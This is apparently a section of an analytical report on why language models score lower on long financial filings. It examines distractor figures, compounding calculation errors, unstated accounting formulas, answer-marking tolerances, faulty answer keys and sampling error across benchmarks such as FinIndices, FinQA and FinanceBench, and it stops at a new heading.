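A filing reports the same measure, such as operating margin, for different years, quarters and divisions. These similar figures (distractors) may lower accuracy more than the length of the text around them. Padding a document with unrelated text, such as Shakespeare's plays, adds length without adding these distractors.

The way language models read suggests why. A mechanism called attention gives each token in the input a score *s* for its relevance and uses the scores to divide a fixed total among the tokens. If *s*\* is the score of the evidence and *s*ⱼ the score of each other token, then:

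attention on the evidence = exp(*s*\*) / (exp(*s*\*) + Σ exp(*s*ⱼ))

The exponential function in attention gives a high-scoring token far more weight than a low-scoring one. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B a token from an on-topic passage that lacked the answer received about 340 times as much attention as a token of repetitive filler.

If the evidence has a weight of 1 and each of 1,000 filler passages has a weight of 0.001, the evidence receives half of the attention. Replacing ten of the filler passages with distractors that each have a weight of 0.34 lowers its share to 19%. Replacing 100 lowers it to 3%, so the first ten distractors cause most of the drop.

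Accuracy followed a similar pattern when Gao and colleagues kept the input at 128,000 tokens and varied the proportion of distractors. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first 10% of distractors caused 58% of the total loss of accuracy. Length also mattered, since cutting the input from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens raised accuracy by about the same amount whether the researchers removed distractors or random passages. Removing distractors worked better only when almost none remained, which is hardly possible in a filing because nearly every table has a column for an earlier year.

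Liu's memory task used two kinds of distractor. Some gave codes for other things, much as a table gives revenue for other years. Others gave a second, contradictory code for the river. In inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, models got 97% to 100% right when there was no contradiction, but 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Nothing in the text indicates which of the contradictory codes is correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. The closest equivalent in a filing is an original figure alongside a restated one, but the document normally explains the difference. Figures for other years have their own labels, and in Liu's short inputs labels were enough for models to find the right code almost every time.

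Labels are harder to use in real tables, where the year may be many rows above the figure. *Show Your Work* gives small models only three pages of a filing, yet 30% of the wrong answers that passed its automatic checks came from the right row but the wrong period or column. When asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months of 2025, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the right line but answered −2,874, the figure in the next column, instead of 3,145. The ten models averaged 79.2% on current-period figures in the main statements but only 46.0% on figures for business segments. Short-passage tests therefore include some of this difficulty, although a whole filing has many more tables that a model could confuse.

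*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) compared similar passages with unrelated ones in inputs of equal length. With 50-word passages, replacing the similar ones with unrelated ones raised a Qwen model's score by 4.5 points. With 80-word passages, the replacement made no difference, possibly because the longer passages contained enough detail for the model to tell them apart. Keeping headings and nearby text with each figure may therefore help.

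Passages similar to the question also affect reasoning differently from obviously irrelevant text. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models reasoned for longer as the distractors became more similar to the question, yet their accuracy fell. Rodionov and colleagues found that models reasoned for less time when the question followed irrelevant text from Shakespeare.

### From padded arithmetic to financial reports

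Padded school arithmetic problems are a poor guide to how much accuracy a model will lose on a filing. They are easier in some ways, because the evidence is in one block, the padding has no competing figures, and the inputs, at 30,000 tokens, are far shorter than the average DocFinQA filing. But blank and masked tokens are unlike anything in a filing, and the largest losses come from small models that few analysts would choose for this work.

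In a rough comparison using GPT-4o, adding 30,000 blank tokens to arithmetic problems lowered accuracy by 7 points, or 8% of the model's correct answers. Giving it the whole filing instead of the gold evidence lowered accuracy on DocMath-Eval's complex long questions by only 1.7 points, or 4% of its correct answers. That loss also includes any failures to find the evidence and any confusion between similar figures. Length alone therefore probably had little effect on those questions, unless useful information elsewhere in the filings made up for it.

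Older results on financial news look much worse. Gupta, Sharma and Zhao (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Long-Context LLMs on Financial Concepts*, tested GPT-4 models on tasks such as identifying companies. According to *TrackMem* (2026), GPT-4o's F1 score on the simplest task fell from 0.99 at 4,000 tokens to 0.40 at 128,000. Longer inputs presumably also contained more news about other companies, so length may not be the main cause. The researchers also saw models stop following instructions in long inputs, which would lower the score even if the models found the right companies.

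The effect of length may also depend on how much reasoning a question requires. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested models on logical deductions of different depths. On the simplest questions, accuracy fell from 99% with a typical input of 133 tokens to 86% with about 2,600. Accuracy also fell by a comparable amount as the number of reasoning steps increased when the amount of text was held constant.

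## More steps, unstated formulas and larger answers

Long-document tests often have harder questions than short-passage tests, so a lower score may have little to do with the document's length. The calculation may take more steps, the question may leave out the formula, or the answer may be a whole table instead of one number. Any of these could also make a question about a single page harder.

### How errors compound

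Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and a single mistake spoils the answer. Its accuracy over *t* steps is then:

accuracy = *p*ᵗ

At 95% accuracy per step, a model's accuracy over five steps is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same rule to calculate how many steps a model can take before its accuracy falls to 50%. The number is ln 0.5 / ln *p*, where *p* is the accuracy per step, which gives about 14 steps at 95% and 69 at 99%. A small improvement per step therefore makes much longer calculations possible.

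The rule explains only part of GPT-4o's low score on DocMath-Eval's complex long questions. These average 4.9 operations, compared with 2.1 in the simple short set. GPT-4o scored 86.0% on the simple short set, which corresponds to about 93% per operation and would give 70% over 4.9 operations. On the complex long questions, it scored 42.0% with the gold evidence. On this estimate, the extra operations account for about 16 of the 44 points between its scores on the two sets.

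The steps of a real calculation are rarely independent, and when their errors share a cause, the rule underestimates accuracy. In the Calder example, a model that uses the row for income before tax will probably do so for both years. If two figures are each right 95% of the time and the errors always coincide, both are right 95% of the time instead of 90%. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in agents, where an early mistake, such as using the wrong column, carries through every later step and produces a consistent but wrong result.

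It is also too pessimistic if the model notices and repairs some of its mistakes. A model that repaired one in five would raise its accuracy per step from 95% to 96%, and its accuracy over five steps from 77% to 82%. But models may not repair their mistakes reliably. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a comparison in which a model with 94% accuracy corrected only about 17% of its own errors, while one with 66% accuracy corrected 27%.

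Accuracy per step can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. The models made more errors when the conversation already contained errors. This effect matters little when calculating a single ratio, because the first mistake already makes the answer wrong.

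Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one reply. Models like these should rarely fail at five steps of arithmetic with known figures, and the harder part of a financial calculation is deciding which figures to use.

### Lookups and aggregations in the same spreadsheets

Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues (2026), in *FinSheet-Bench*, compared easy and hard questions about the same documents. They created 24 spreadsheets modelled on eight real ones from private equity, a business in which funds buy and later sell companies. The largest lists 152 companies in eight funds. Each model received a whole spreadsheet as plain text, with one question and no solved examples. These are some of the results:

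| Type of question | Example | All ten model set-ups | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lookup | How many funds are there? | 89.1% | 93.6% |
| Aggregation | Average value of the companies in each fund when it bought them | 53.7% | 76.2% |
| Counting | Number of unsold investments in each fund | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| Complex aggregation | Median ratio of net debt to EBITDA, a measure of profit | 19.6% | 33.3% |

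File length cannot explain most of these differences, because the researchers asked nearly every type of question about the same files. Models tended to score lower on longer files, but for the best three models, length accounted for only 30% of the variation in scores between files. The longer files also had more funds and more complicated layouts.

The 19.6% score for "complex aggregation" comes from a single question, which the researchers asked 230 times across models and files, so it may not apply to other difficult calculations. The paper prints the question in an abbreviated form, in which it is unclear whether the answer is one median or one for each fund. The ten set-ups include GPT-3.5 Turbo and other old models, and the best individual model reached 47.8%.

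Four of the five best models correctly answered every question about what one company was worth when a fund bought it, so reading individual cells was not the main difficulty. But the models had to calculate without running code, and finding a median over dozens of companies is a task that programs do well. Ravnik and colleagues suggest having the model extract the figures and letting software do the calculations.

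Reasoning before answering also raised overall scores, from 57.7% to 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 66.7% to 80.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt asked for "direct, concise answers", which may have discouraged models without a reasoning mode from writing out their steps. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that models could locate facts in excerpts from annual reports but often failed at calculations with several steps. That result also concerns the question's difficulty rather than the document's length.

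### A total that no report contains

Some calculations require a formula that the question does not give. FinIndices, the test that Tong and colleagues released in July 2026, measures how much this matters. It covers 829 listed companies and 384 financial measures, with full financial statements of up to about 32,000 tokens as inputs. One question asks for Dongtian Micro's operating expenses over the twelve months to 30 June 2025.

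No single report contains this figure. The half-year report covers only January to June, and the annual report covers the previous calendar year. Analysts therefore calculate a trailing-twelve-months figure:

trailing twelve months = current year-to-date + last full year − last year-to-date

Subtracting the first half of 2024 from the whole of 2024 leaves the second half, and adding the first half of 2025 completes the twelve months. The formula in the prompt defines operating expenses as the sum of three items, given here in thousands of yuan:

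| Expense | First half of 2025 | Full year 2024 | First half of 2024 | Trailing twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 2,789 | 4,958 | 2,237 | 5,510 |
| Administrative | 16,555 | 34,544 | 12,032 | 39,067 |
| Financial | −2,458 | −6,779 | −3,844 | −5,393 |

The unrounded figures add up to about 39.185 million yuan, or 3,918.49 in the required unit of ten thousand yuan. To reach this answer, a model must choose three of the six reports in the input, ignore the parent company's separate statements, read nine figures and handle the negative signs. A model that used only the 2024 annual report would get 3,272.26, which looks equally plausible.

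The answer key gives 3,606.24, which matches neither figure. In their worked solution, Tong and colleagues attribute it to "netting adjustments" that do not appear in the formula. A model that followed the formula exactly would therefore be marked wrong. When given the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 59% of the single-value questions that, like this one, combine several periods with accounting judgement. Faulty answer keys may account for some of the failures.

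### The same questions without the formula

Tong and colleagues ran their questions twice, once with the formula in the prompt and once without it. The test set has 483 questions with a single value as the answer and 157 that require a table. Three experts checked each question, and at least two had to agree on the answer. Scores for tables were much lower on the parts of the data that did not go through this review. On the test set, the leading models scored as follows:

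| Model | Single value, with formula | Single value, without | Table, with formulas | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 78.5% | 58.2% | 72.8% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |

This comparison isolates the effect of the missing formula much better than comparing two tests would, because the questions and documents stay the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 15 points on single values and more than 32 on tables.

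The larger loss on tables is roughly what would result from having to work out several formulas instead of one. Without being given the formula, Gemini kept about 82% of its accuracy on single values. A table has an average of 7.75 values covering about two periods, so it contains roughly four different measures, each with its own formula. If Gemini had an independent 82% chance of working out each formula, it would keep about 44% of its accuracy on tables and score 31%. It actually scored 38.2%, so the loss can be explained without assuming that formulas are harder to recall when the answer is a table.

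Tong and colleagues call the drop a "Knowledge Bottleneck" and conclude that models lack the accounting knowledge to derive the measures themselves. Some of their examples support this. When asked for a company's "net income from value changes", one model reported only the line for changes in fair value, a loss of 24.5 units. The expected answer was a gain of 289.1, because the measure also includes investment income and gains on currencies and hedging.

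Other formulas depend on convention. Return on assets is profit divided by assets, but an analyst can use either the assets at the end of the period or the average over the period. FinIndices uses the average, which gives 1.217% for one company. A model that used the closing balance answered 1.208% and was marked wrong. The formula for turnover days assumes a 360-day year, although many analysts use 365. If a company collects its receivables five times a year, it waits an average of 72 days for payment using a 360-day year and 73 using a 365-day year.

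Tong and colleagues also took their formulas from several sources: 58% from a framework for analysing financial reports, 35% from Chinese accounting standards and the rest from textbooks. Even a model that could reproduce every accepted definition would have no sure way to pick the one used in the answer key.

The same problem affects their evidence that training can restore the missing knowledge. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 6,301 worked solutions. Without formulas, its accuracy rose from 47.9% to 56.5% on single values and from 15.3% to 19.1% on tables. The solutions could have taught it accounting, the test's own conventions, or both. To find out which, researchers would have to check each wrong answer against the other accepted definitions.

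### Whether producing a table drains reasoning

Even with the formulas, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower on tables (70.7%) than on single values (79.6%). Tong and colleagues argue that the effort of producing a table "actively drains models' reasoning capacity". But a table counts as correct only if every required value is right, so scores would likely be lower on tables even without such a drain.

In fact, the table score is surprisingly high. If Gemini got each value right 79.6% of the time and its errors were independent, its accuracy on a table of 7.75 values would be:

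0.796^7.75 ≈ 0.17

If errors were independent, Gemini would score 17% on tables of average size, far below the 70.7% it achieved. Tables vary in size, so the calculation is approximate, but even if every table had only two values, the minimum in FinIndices, independent errors would give 63%. Gemini would need to get about 96% of the individual values right to score 70.7% on tables of average size with independent errors.

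The errors are clearly not independent. Values in a table share formulas and source documents, so a model that calculates a measure correctly for one period will often do so for every period. If the values in a table were all right or all wrong together, Gemini would score 79.6% on tables, 9 points more than it did. The expected score without any drain is therefore between 17% and 79.6%, depending on how closely the errors are linked. The observed score falls within that range, so we cannot tell from it whether a drain exists.

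The two sets of questions also differ in what they ask. With formulas supplied, Gemini scored 64.0% on tables and 84.9% on single values when a question only required it to match a balance on one date with a total over a period, as turnover ratios do. When questions also involved several reporting periods, it did better on tables, scoring 90.6% compared with 74.7%. There were only 32 tables of the second kind, so chance may explain part of the difference, but if producing a table generally weakened reasoning, Gemini should not have done better on tables.

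#### The case studies

Tong and colleagues support their claim with two case studies, which they describe as controlled. In one, Gemini correctly calculated the yearly growth in net assets for the company Xinlaifu when this was the only question. When it had to produce a table for another company, Tongdahai, it compared the latest balance with the one at the start of the year instead of the one a year earlier. It reported a fall of 3.25%, but the correct figure was 4.22%.

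In the other case, Gemini had to calculate operating income as a share of total profit. It did this correctly when asked a single question about ST Tongde. In a table for Zhenyu Tech, it left out impairment losses (reductions in the recorded value of assets) and answered 129.82% instead of 94.06%.

Both comparisons change the company along with the format, so either could explain the error. For example, the model would get the right answer for a company with negligible impairment losses even if it ignored them. Gemini also got only one measure wrong in each case. It got the other two right for Tongdahai and the other four right for Zhenyu Tech, including some that required several steps. A controlled test would have the model calculate Tongdahai's growth in net assets both alone and as part of the table, and would repeat this for many companies.

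#### Experiments that keep the questions the same

In *REST*, Pan, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models each mathematics problem alone, then in a prompt with several others, and marked every answer separately. On easy school problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.20% with one problem at a time and 96.16% with bundles of three to twelve. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, its score fell from 81.66% to 52.49% with bundles of two to five. Asking for several answers at once can therefore lower accuracy a great deal, but mainly when each problem is hard.

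Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) found no loss of accuracy in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, where they put up to 15 questions from the same set in one prompt. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 rose from 75.0% to 78.2%. The researchers suggest that the models applied patterns from earlier questions to later ones, and note that models sometimes ran out of tokens when they worked on a question alone. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from a single set, on which its accuracy rose from 71% to 97%, so the average may exaggerate the benefit. Values in a financial table also share patterns, which could offset some of the accuracy lost when a model calculates several at once.

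The answer format could separately lower scores. FinIndices requires tables in HTML or JSON, which software can read. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared answers in such formats with free-text answers to the same questions. With only a format request in the prompt, six open models lost between 1 and 7 points on average, while three recent proprietary models lost nothing. Most of the loss disappeared when models could reason before formatting.

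Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found larger effects on difficult mathematics. A detailed JSON template made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens, which may be why Lee and colleagues saw no loss for the same model. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on competition problems fell from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven out of 133.

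Accuracy also depends on how the software obtains the required format. In tests of three open models, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Using software to block any output outside the required format lowered accuracy by between 1 and 25 points.

The leading models in FinIndices reasoned before they answered, and the prompt described the required format in words, which suggests that formatting alone did little to lower their scores. Having to work out several difficult values together may have lowered them more, but FinIndices does not measure that effect separately.

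### Unstated conventions in zero-shot tests

A solved example shows a model how to do a calculation, and it can also show which conventions the test uses, such as average balances, a 360-day year or a particular definition of capital. In a zero-shot test, the model has to guess any convention that the prompt leaves out, so a low score reflects both ignorance of accounting and reasonable choices that differ from the answer key.

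Which FinIndices score is more useful depends on whether users supply the formulas. A company with standard definitions can put them in the prompt, so the score with formulas is the better guide for it. Someone who just asks for a return on assets is closer to the condition without formulas, but might accept either 1.217% or 1.208%, especially if the model explained which balance it had used.

An analyst who was unsure could also ask for clarification. Most of these tests allow only one reply, so they give no credit for noticing that a question is incomplete. *QuestBench* (2025) removes a fact from a problem and has the model choose which question would recover it. Models were nearly perfect on school mathematics but struggled to exceed 50% on logic and planning problems. Asking about an accounting convention may be different from either task, because the model first has to recognise that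 more than one definition is in use.

Unstated formulas also complicate comparisons between short and long tests. FinQA's questions mostly require simple changes, ratios and shares, while many of FinIndices' measures have specialised definitions. A model could therefore score lower on FinIndices even if it found every figure in the statements. To measure how the longer document affects accuracy, researchers would need to compare results on the excerpt and the full statements with the formula supplied, then repeat the comparison without the formula.

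## How numerical answers are marked, and errors in the answer keys

Premise 4 is that low scores on long documents are caused by the models' mistakes rather than by faults in the tests. A test can lower scores by using wrong answer keys or rejecting correct answers, but it can also raise them by accepting wrong answers. If a short-passage test is marked more leniently than a long-document test, a model will seem to lose accuracy on long documents even when it does equally well on both.

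### One answer under five rules

Suppose the profit of one of Calder's divisions fell from $42.0 million to $36.8 million, and a question asks for the percentage change. The exact result is −12.381%, and the answer key has −12.4%. The table shows which answers five common kinds of rule would accept:

| Model's answer | Correct? | Exact text | Within 1% | Within 0.2% | Within 1%, ignoring sign and scale | Language model as judge |
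|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −12.4% | Yes | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| −12.38% | Yes | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept | Probably accept |
| −0.124 | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Probably accept |
| A fall of 12.4% | Yes | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| A rise of 12.4% | No | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| −12.5% | No | Reject | Accept | Reject | Accept | Probably reject |

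The percentages in the column headings are tolerances, the largest relative error that a rule accepts:

|answer − key| / |key| ≤ tolerance

By this measure, −12.38% is 0.16% away from the key and −12.5% is 0.8% away. Software that looks only for a number reads "a fall of 12.4%" as plus 12.4 and treats −0.124 as a hundred times too small.

Financial tests differ in how strictly they mark answers. Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, report that BizBench, a collection that includes versions of FinQA and TAT-QA, allows an error of 1%, while FinanceMath, a test of financial calculations, ignores units and signs. Their own rule allows only 0.2%, but they also tell the model the required unit, sign, percentage format and number of decimal places, which should make it less likely to answer in another format, such as −0.124.

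A strict tolerance can reject correct rounding. If the key were −12.35%, the rounded answer −12.4% would differ by 0.4% and fail the 0.2% rule. An answer that uses a different accounting convention from the key may also pass or fail simply because of the size of the difference. In the FinIndices example about return on assets, the answers 1.217% and 1.208% differ by 0.7%, so a 1% rule would accept both. Turnover is 72 or 73 days, depending on the length of the year, and these differ by 1.4%, so the same rule would accept only one.

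### Language models as judges

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) uses a language model to compare answers with the key by meaning instead of as text. It revises a test with 1,082 questions about long PDFs, roughly a tenth of them on financial reports. The original software extracted a short answer and compared it with the key as text, so 1358000 did not match 1,358,000. No answer to six of the questions could be marked correct, because the software could not read the key.

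Zhang's judge receives the question, the answer key and the model's full response. It ignores differences in wording, units and separators, but rejects a different value or a list of guesses that includes the right one. The judge is not given the document, so it cannot reject a correct answer by misreading a scanned page. Without the document, though, it has to treat the key as correct and cannot detect errors in it.

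Judges can also disagree with each other. The blog post *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, by theagenticanalyst, describes asking two models whether a correct answer would fail under each of 73 suspect answer keys. GPT-5.6 Sol said yes for 54 and Claude Opus 5 for 29, and they agreed on only 26. When 20 cases were repeated unchanged, Claude gave the same verdict in 19 and GPT in 11. However, these keys were for open-ended research questions, and judging whether −12.4% matches −0.124 should be much easier.

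### When marking is too lenient

The marking rule can change a score as much as the choice of model. In Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval*, ChatGPT answered 500 questions that each asked for a single figure. It matched the key exactly on 64.2% of them and came within 5% on 81.8%, so the same answers score almost 18 points higher under the looser rule. If a short-passage test allows a 5% tolerance and a long-document test requires an exact match, a model could therefore score much lower on the second test even if the documents made no difference.

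The rule also changed the gap between products. With exact matching, Claude connected to Daloopa's own data scored 91.6%, 27 points more than ChatGPT. With a 1% tolerance, its lead was about 19 points.

A 5% tolerance is risky for lookups, because neighbouring figures in a filing are often close in value. Calder's income from operations was $58.8 million in 2024 and $61.2 million in 2023. If a model were asked for the 2024 figure and gave the 2023 one, its answer would be 4.1% off and would still be marked correct.

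FinIndices is lenient in a different way. Tong and colleagues give a table credit only if it contains every required value, but their formula doesn't check where in the table each value appears. A model that swapped the figures for 2023 and 2024 would still get full marks. *NumTrace* (2026), a method for checking the work of financial agents, avoids this problem by marking a number's value separately from what the number refers to.

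### Audits of FinQA and TAT-QA

Tang and colleagues checked BizBench's versions of the two tests, CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA. Two graduate students reviewed each question, and two qualified financial analysts settled disagreements. They found these faults:

| Test set | Questions | Wrong answers in the key | Unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 (6.9%) | 58 (7.3%) |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 (6.6%) | 9 (3.1%) |

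Some of the mistakes may come from BizBench's adaptation rather than the original tests, but the original checks would not have caught everything. Zhu and colleagues had two people verify each TAT-QA annotation in turn, though all the verifiers were students. Chen and colleagues examined 50 of FinQANet's errors and attributed them to missing facts, weak financial knowledge and poor numerical reasoning, but did not list faulty answer keys as a cause.

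Tang and colleagues then compared scores on the original questions with scores on the corrected ones. The second set of scores also uses their stricter marking:

| Test set | DeepSeek-V3, original | DeepSeek-V3, corrected | DeepSeek-R1, original | DeepSeek-R1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 61.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 87.4% |
| CodeTAT-QA | 89.2% | 91.7% | 89.6% | 93.8% |

The corrections listed for CodeFinQA cannot explain the whole increase. DeepSeek-V3 gained 188 correct answers and DeepSeek-R1 gained 211, but the reviewers corrected or clarified only 113 questions. At least 75 of DeepSeek-V3's extra correct answers and 98 of DeepSeek-R1's must therefore have another cause. The new instructions on format are the most likely one, because a model that answered 12.4 when the original key had 0.124 would have been marked wrong even with a 1% tolerance.

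If FinQA's own test set has similar faults, they could explain many of the best models' remaining errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 17.3% of the questions. If it missed every question with a wrong answer key and half of the unclear ones, those questions would account for between 10 and 11 of the 17.3 percentage points.

### How wrong keys affect the measured loss

Asking the same questions with excerpts and whole filings cancels most of the effect of wrong keys, but not all of it. If a share *e* of the keys is wrong and the model never matches a wrong key:

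measured accuracy = (1 − *e*) × true accuracy

With 7% of the keys wrong, a model with true accuracies of 80% on excerpts and 55% on whole filings would score 74.4% and 51.2%, a drop of about 23 points instead of 25. Wrong keys therefore make the drop look slightly smaller, so errors in FinQA's answers cannot explain the 27 points that GPT-3.5 lost in DocFinQA.

The formula also implies that wrong keys lower strong models' scores more than weak models' scores. Tang and colleagues' results on 200 FinanceMath questions fit this pattern. After corrections and stricter marking, DeepSeek-R1 rose from 71.0% to 83.5%, while DeepSeek-V3 rose only from 58.5% to 59.5%. DeepSeek-R1's lead nearly doubled, from 12.5 to 24 percentage points.

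### Two versions of FinanceBench's answers

The main fault found so far in FinanceBench concerns units. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) compared the two public files that contain answers to the 150 sample questions. For 15 of the 51 answers it could compare as numbers, the files differed by a factor of exactly 100, as when one file has 1.9% and the other has 0.019. A researcher who used the second file for automatic marking could reject correct answers on 10% of the questions.

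This does not affect the original results, because Islam and colleagues marked the answers by hand. They also accepted some answers with a different figure, which automatic marking would probably reject. Later scores on FinanceBench may therefore differ from the 2023 scores partly because of the marking.

The page numbers for the evidence can also cause errors, because they start at 0 and software that counts pages from 1 will fetch the page before the right one. An experiment with this mistake would give the model the wrong "gold" page or count a successful search as a failure. All 189 quoted passages did appear on the pages that the dataset cites. Tesseract Academy did not recalculate the answers from the filings, so its audit does not show how many are wrong.

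### Errors in long-document keys

Answer keys for long documents are harder to check because another page may contain a different figure. Zhang changed 106 of the 1,082 annotations in MMLongBench-Doc:

| Fault | Annotations |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 26 |
| Faulty question, such as one with the wrong year or page | 19 |
| Ambiguous question | 19 |
| Incomplete answer | 16 |
| Key says "not answerable", but the document has the answer | 14 |
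| Wrong document supplied | 10 |
| Key has an answer that the document does not support | 2 |

One question asks for the percentage change in Amazon's return allowance from 2016 to 2017. The allowance fell from 156 to 62, so the answer is −60.3%, but the key had 60.3%. Another asks for "total debt" in a filing that lists short-term borrowings, long-term debt and lease liabilities separately. Zhang had to name the balance-sheet lines in the question so that it had only one answer.

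The 106 changes amount to 9.8% of the test, but this is not an estimate of its error rate. Zhang, who works for a company that makes document-search software, looked at questions that one system had answered confidently but, according to the key, wrongly. Errors in the key are more common among such questions than in the test as a whole. However, Zhang left about 95 disputed answers unchanged for lack of proof that the key was wrong.

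Careful checking doesn't always prevent errors. For *BigFinanceBench* (2026), a second finance expert recalculated every answer, and 81% of the 928 items received substantive comments or edits. Even so, theagenticanalyst, who has a competing product, reports problems in 12% of the public questions. According to the answer key for one of them, a fund's managers received more than the fund had earned. The annotators for *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* had no time limit and were told to double-check every answer, but reviewers still had to correct some of their work.

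Other audits found few errors. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), two experts reviewed a tenth of a multilingual test of financial evidence and corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another. These corrections changed models' scores on the reviewed questions by at most 1.4 points.

Long-document tests can also fail because the evidence is missing from the model's input. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) describes a check for this in a test on corporate documents such as certificates of incorporation. The supporting quotation was in the input for 416 labels and missing for 5, and the check was inconclusive for the other 49. The same check would be useful for FinanceBench, where Islam and colleagues cut off the ends of long filings.

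Tang, E and colleagues (2026), in *FinMMDocR*, re-annotated 600 of DocMath-Eval's complex long questions, including all 300 in testmini. The paper reports that 80 of 600 questions needed changes to their solutions, but this count seems to refer to a separate set of new questions that language models had helped to draft, so it is not an error rate for DocMath-Eval.

Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain why GPT-4o scored 86.0% on DocMath-Eval's simple short set and 42.0% on its complex long set with gold evidence. If its true accuracy were 86.0% on both, about half of the complex long keys would have to be wrong, but reviewers rated the final answer as good in 97.9% of their sample.

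### FinIndices before and after an expert audit

In FinIndices, faulty keys may have had an effect of that size. Its questions come in three parts, called splits: one for training models, one for development and one for the final test. With formulas supplied, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much higher on the test split:

| Task | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | 66.3% | 69.1% | 79.6% |
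| Table | 34.5% | 26.6% | 70.7% |

Software produced the answers for all three splits by applying formulas to figures from the statements. Experts then checked only the test split and corrected its errors. No two of the three experts agreed on 29 of the 684 original test questions. Tong and colleagues dropped these and 15 unanswerable questions, leaving 640. In their appendix, they analyse only the test split and do not explain the difference in scores.

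The mix of question types explains very little. The paper reports that Gemini's accuracy on test tables ranges from 63.6% to 90.6% across four types of question. With the development split's mix of questions, these accuracies would give an overall score of 69.5%, only about a point lower.

Chance and the dropped questions are also too small to explain the 44-point gap. The development split has 143 tables and the test split has 157, so each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. Even if all 44 dropped questions had asked for tables and Gemini had got every one wrong, it would still have scored 55% on the test split.

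Wrong keys fit the development results well. If Gemini's true accuracy on single values was the same in both splits, about 13% of the development keys would have to be wrong to lower its score from 79.6% to 69.1%. A table has 7.75 values on average, and one wrong value in the key is enough to fail a correct answer. If 13% of the values were wrong independently, only about a third of the tables would have a fully correct key:

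0.867^7.75 ≈ 0.33

Gemini would then score about 23% on development tables, close to its actual 26.6%. The same calculation gives 17% for the training split, where Gemini scored 34.5%, so errors in that split would have to be concentrated in fewer tables.

Wrong keys should also have lowered the score of GLM-5, a weaker model, but it scored about 51% on single values in all three splits. The wrong keys may be mostly for questions that GLM-5 gets wrong anyway. On tables, it showed the same pattern as Gemini, scoring 12.6% in the development split and 35.0% in the test split. The splits may also differ in ways that the paper does not report, such as input length. Wrong keys are still the most likely explanation for the gap on tables, and the scores from the unaudited splits are poor evidence of what models can do.

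### Sampling error on small tests

Even a test with perfect keys gives an imprecise score if it has few questions. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is at its largest:

90 questions: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 90) ≈ 10.3 percentage points

133 questions: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 133) ≈ 8.5 percentage points

A score of 50% on 90 questions is compatible with a true accuracy between about 40% and 60%. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test on a large archive of US Treasury bulletins, has 133 questions, so the range for the same score is about 41% to 59%. Halving that margin of error would take four times as many questions.

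Tong and colleagues ran Gemini three times on the 157 test tables with formulas, and its scores had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The margin of error from having so few tables is more than 20 times as large, and running the model again does not reduce it.

Comparing two conditions on the same questions is more precise than comparing separate tests, but the margin can still be wide. If *b* is the number of questions that a model gets right only with the excerpt, *c* the number it gets right only with the whole filing and *N* the total, the margin of error for the overstatement is approximately:

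1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*) / *N*

In the example at the start, *b* was 30, *c* was 5 and *N* was 100, so the overstatement is 25 points with a margin of about 10.5. It is clearly above zero, but its size is uncertain.

In FinanceBench, GPT-4-Turbo got 10 fewer of the 150 questions right with the whole filing than with the gold pages. This loss of 6.7 points is less certain. If it got 10 questions right only with the gold pages and none only with the whole filing, the margin of error would be 4 points. If those counts were 20 and 10, the margin would be about 7 points, and the loss could be due to chance.

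## How models compare with human experts

Many of these tests report a human baseline, which is people's accuracy on the same questions. The baseline is a target for models. It also bears on premise 4, because a question is probably sound if experts can reach the answer in the key. But a baseline depends on who the people were, how long they had and what tools they used. Agents did better than people in one 2026 trial and worse in another.

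### Two analysts and 25 questions

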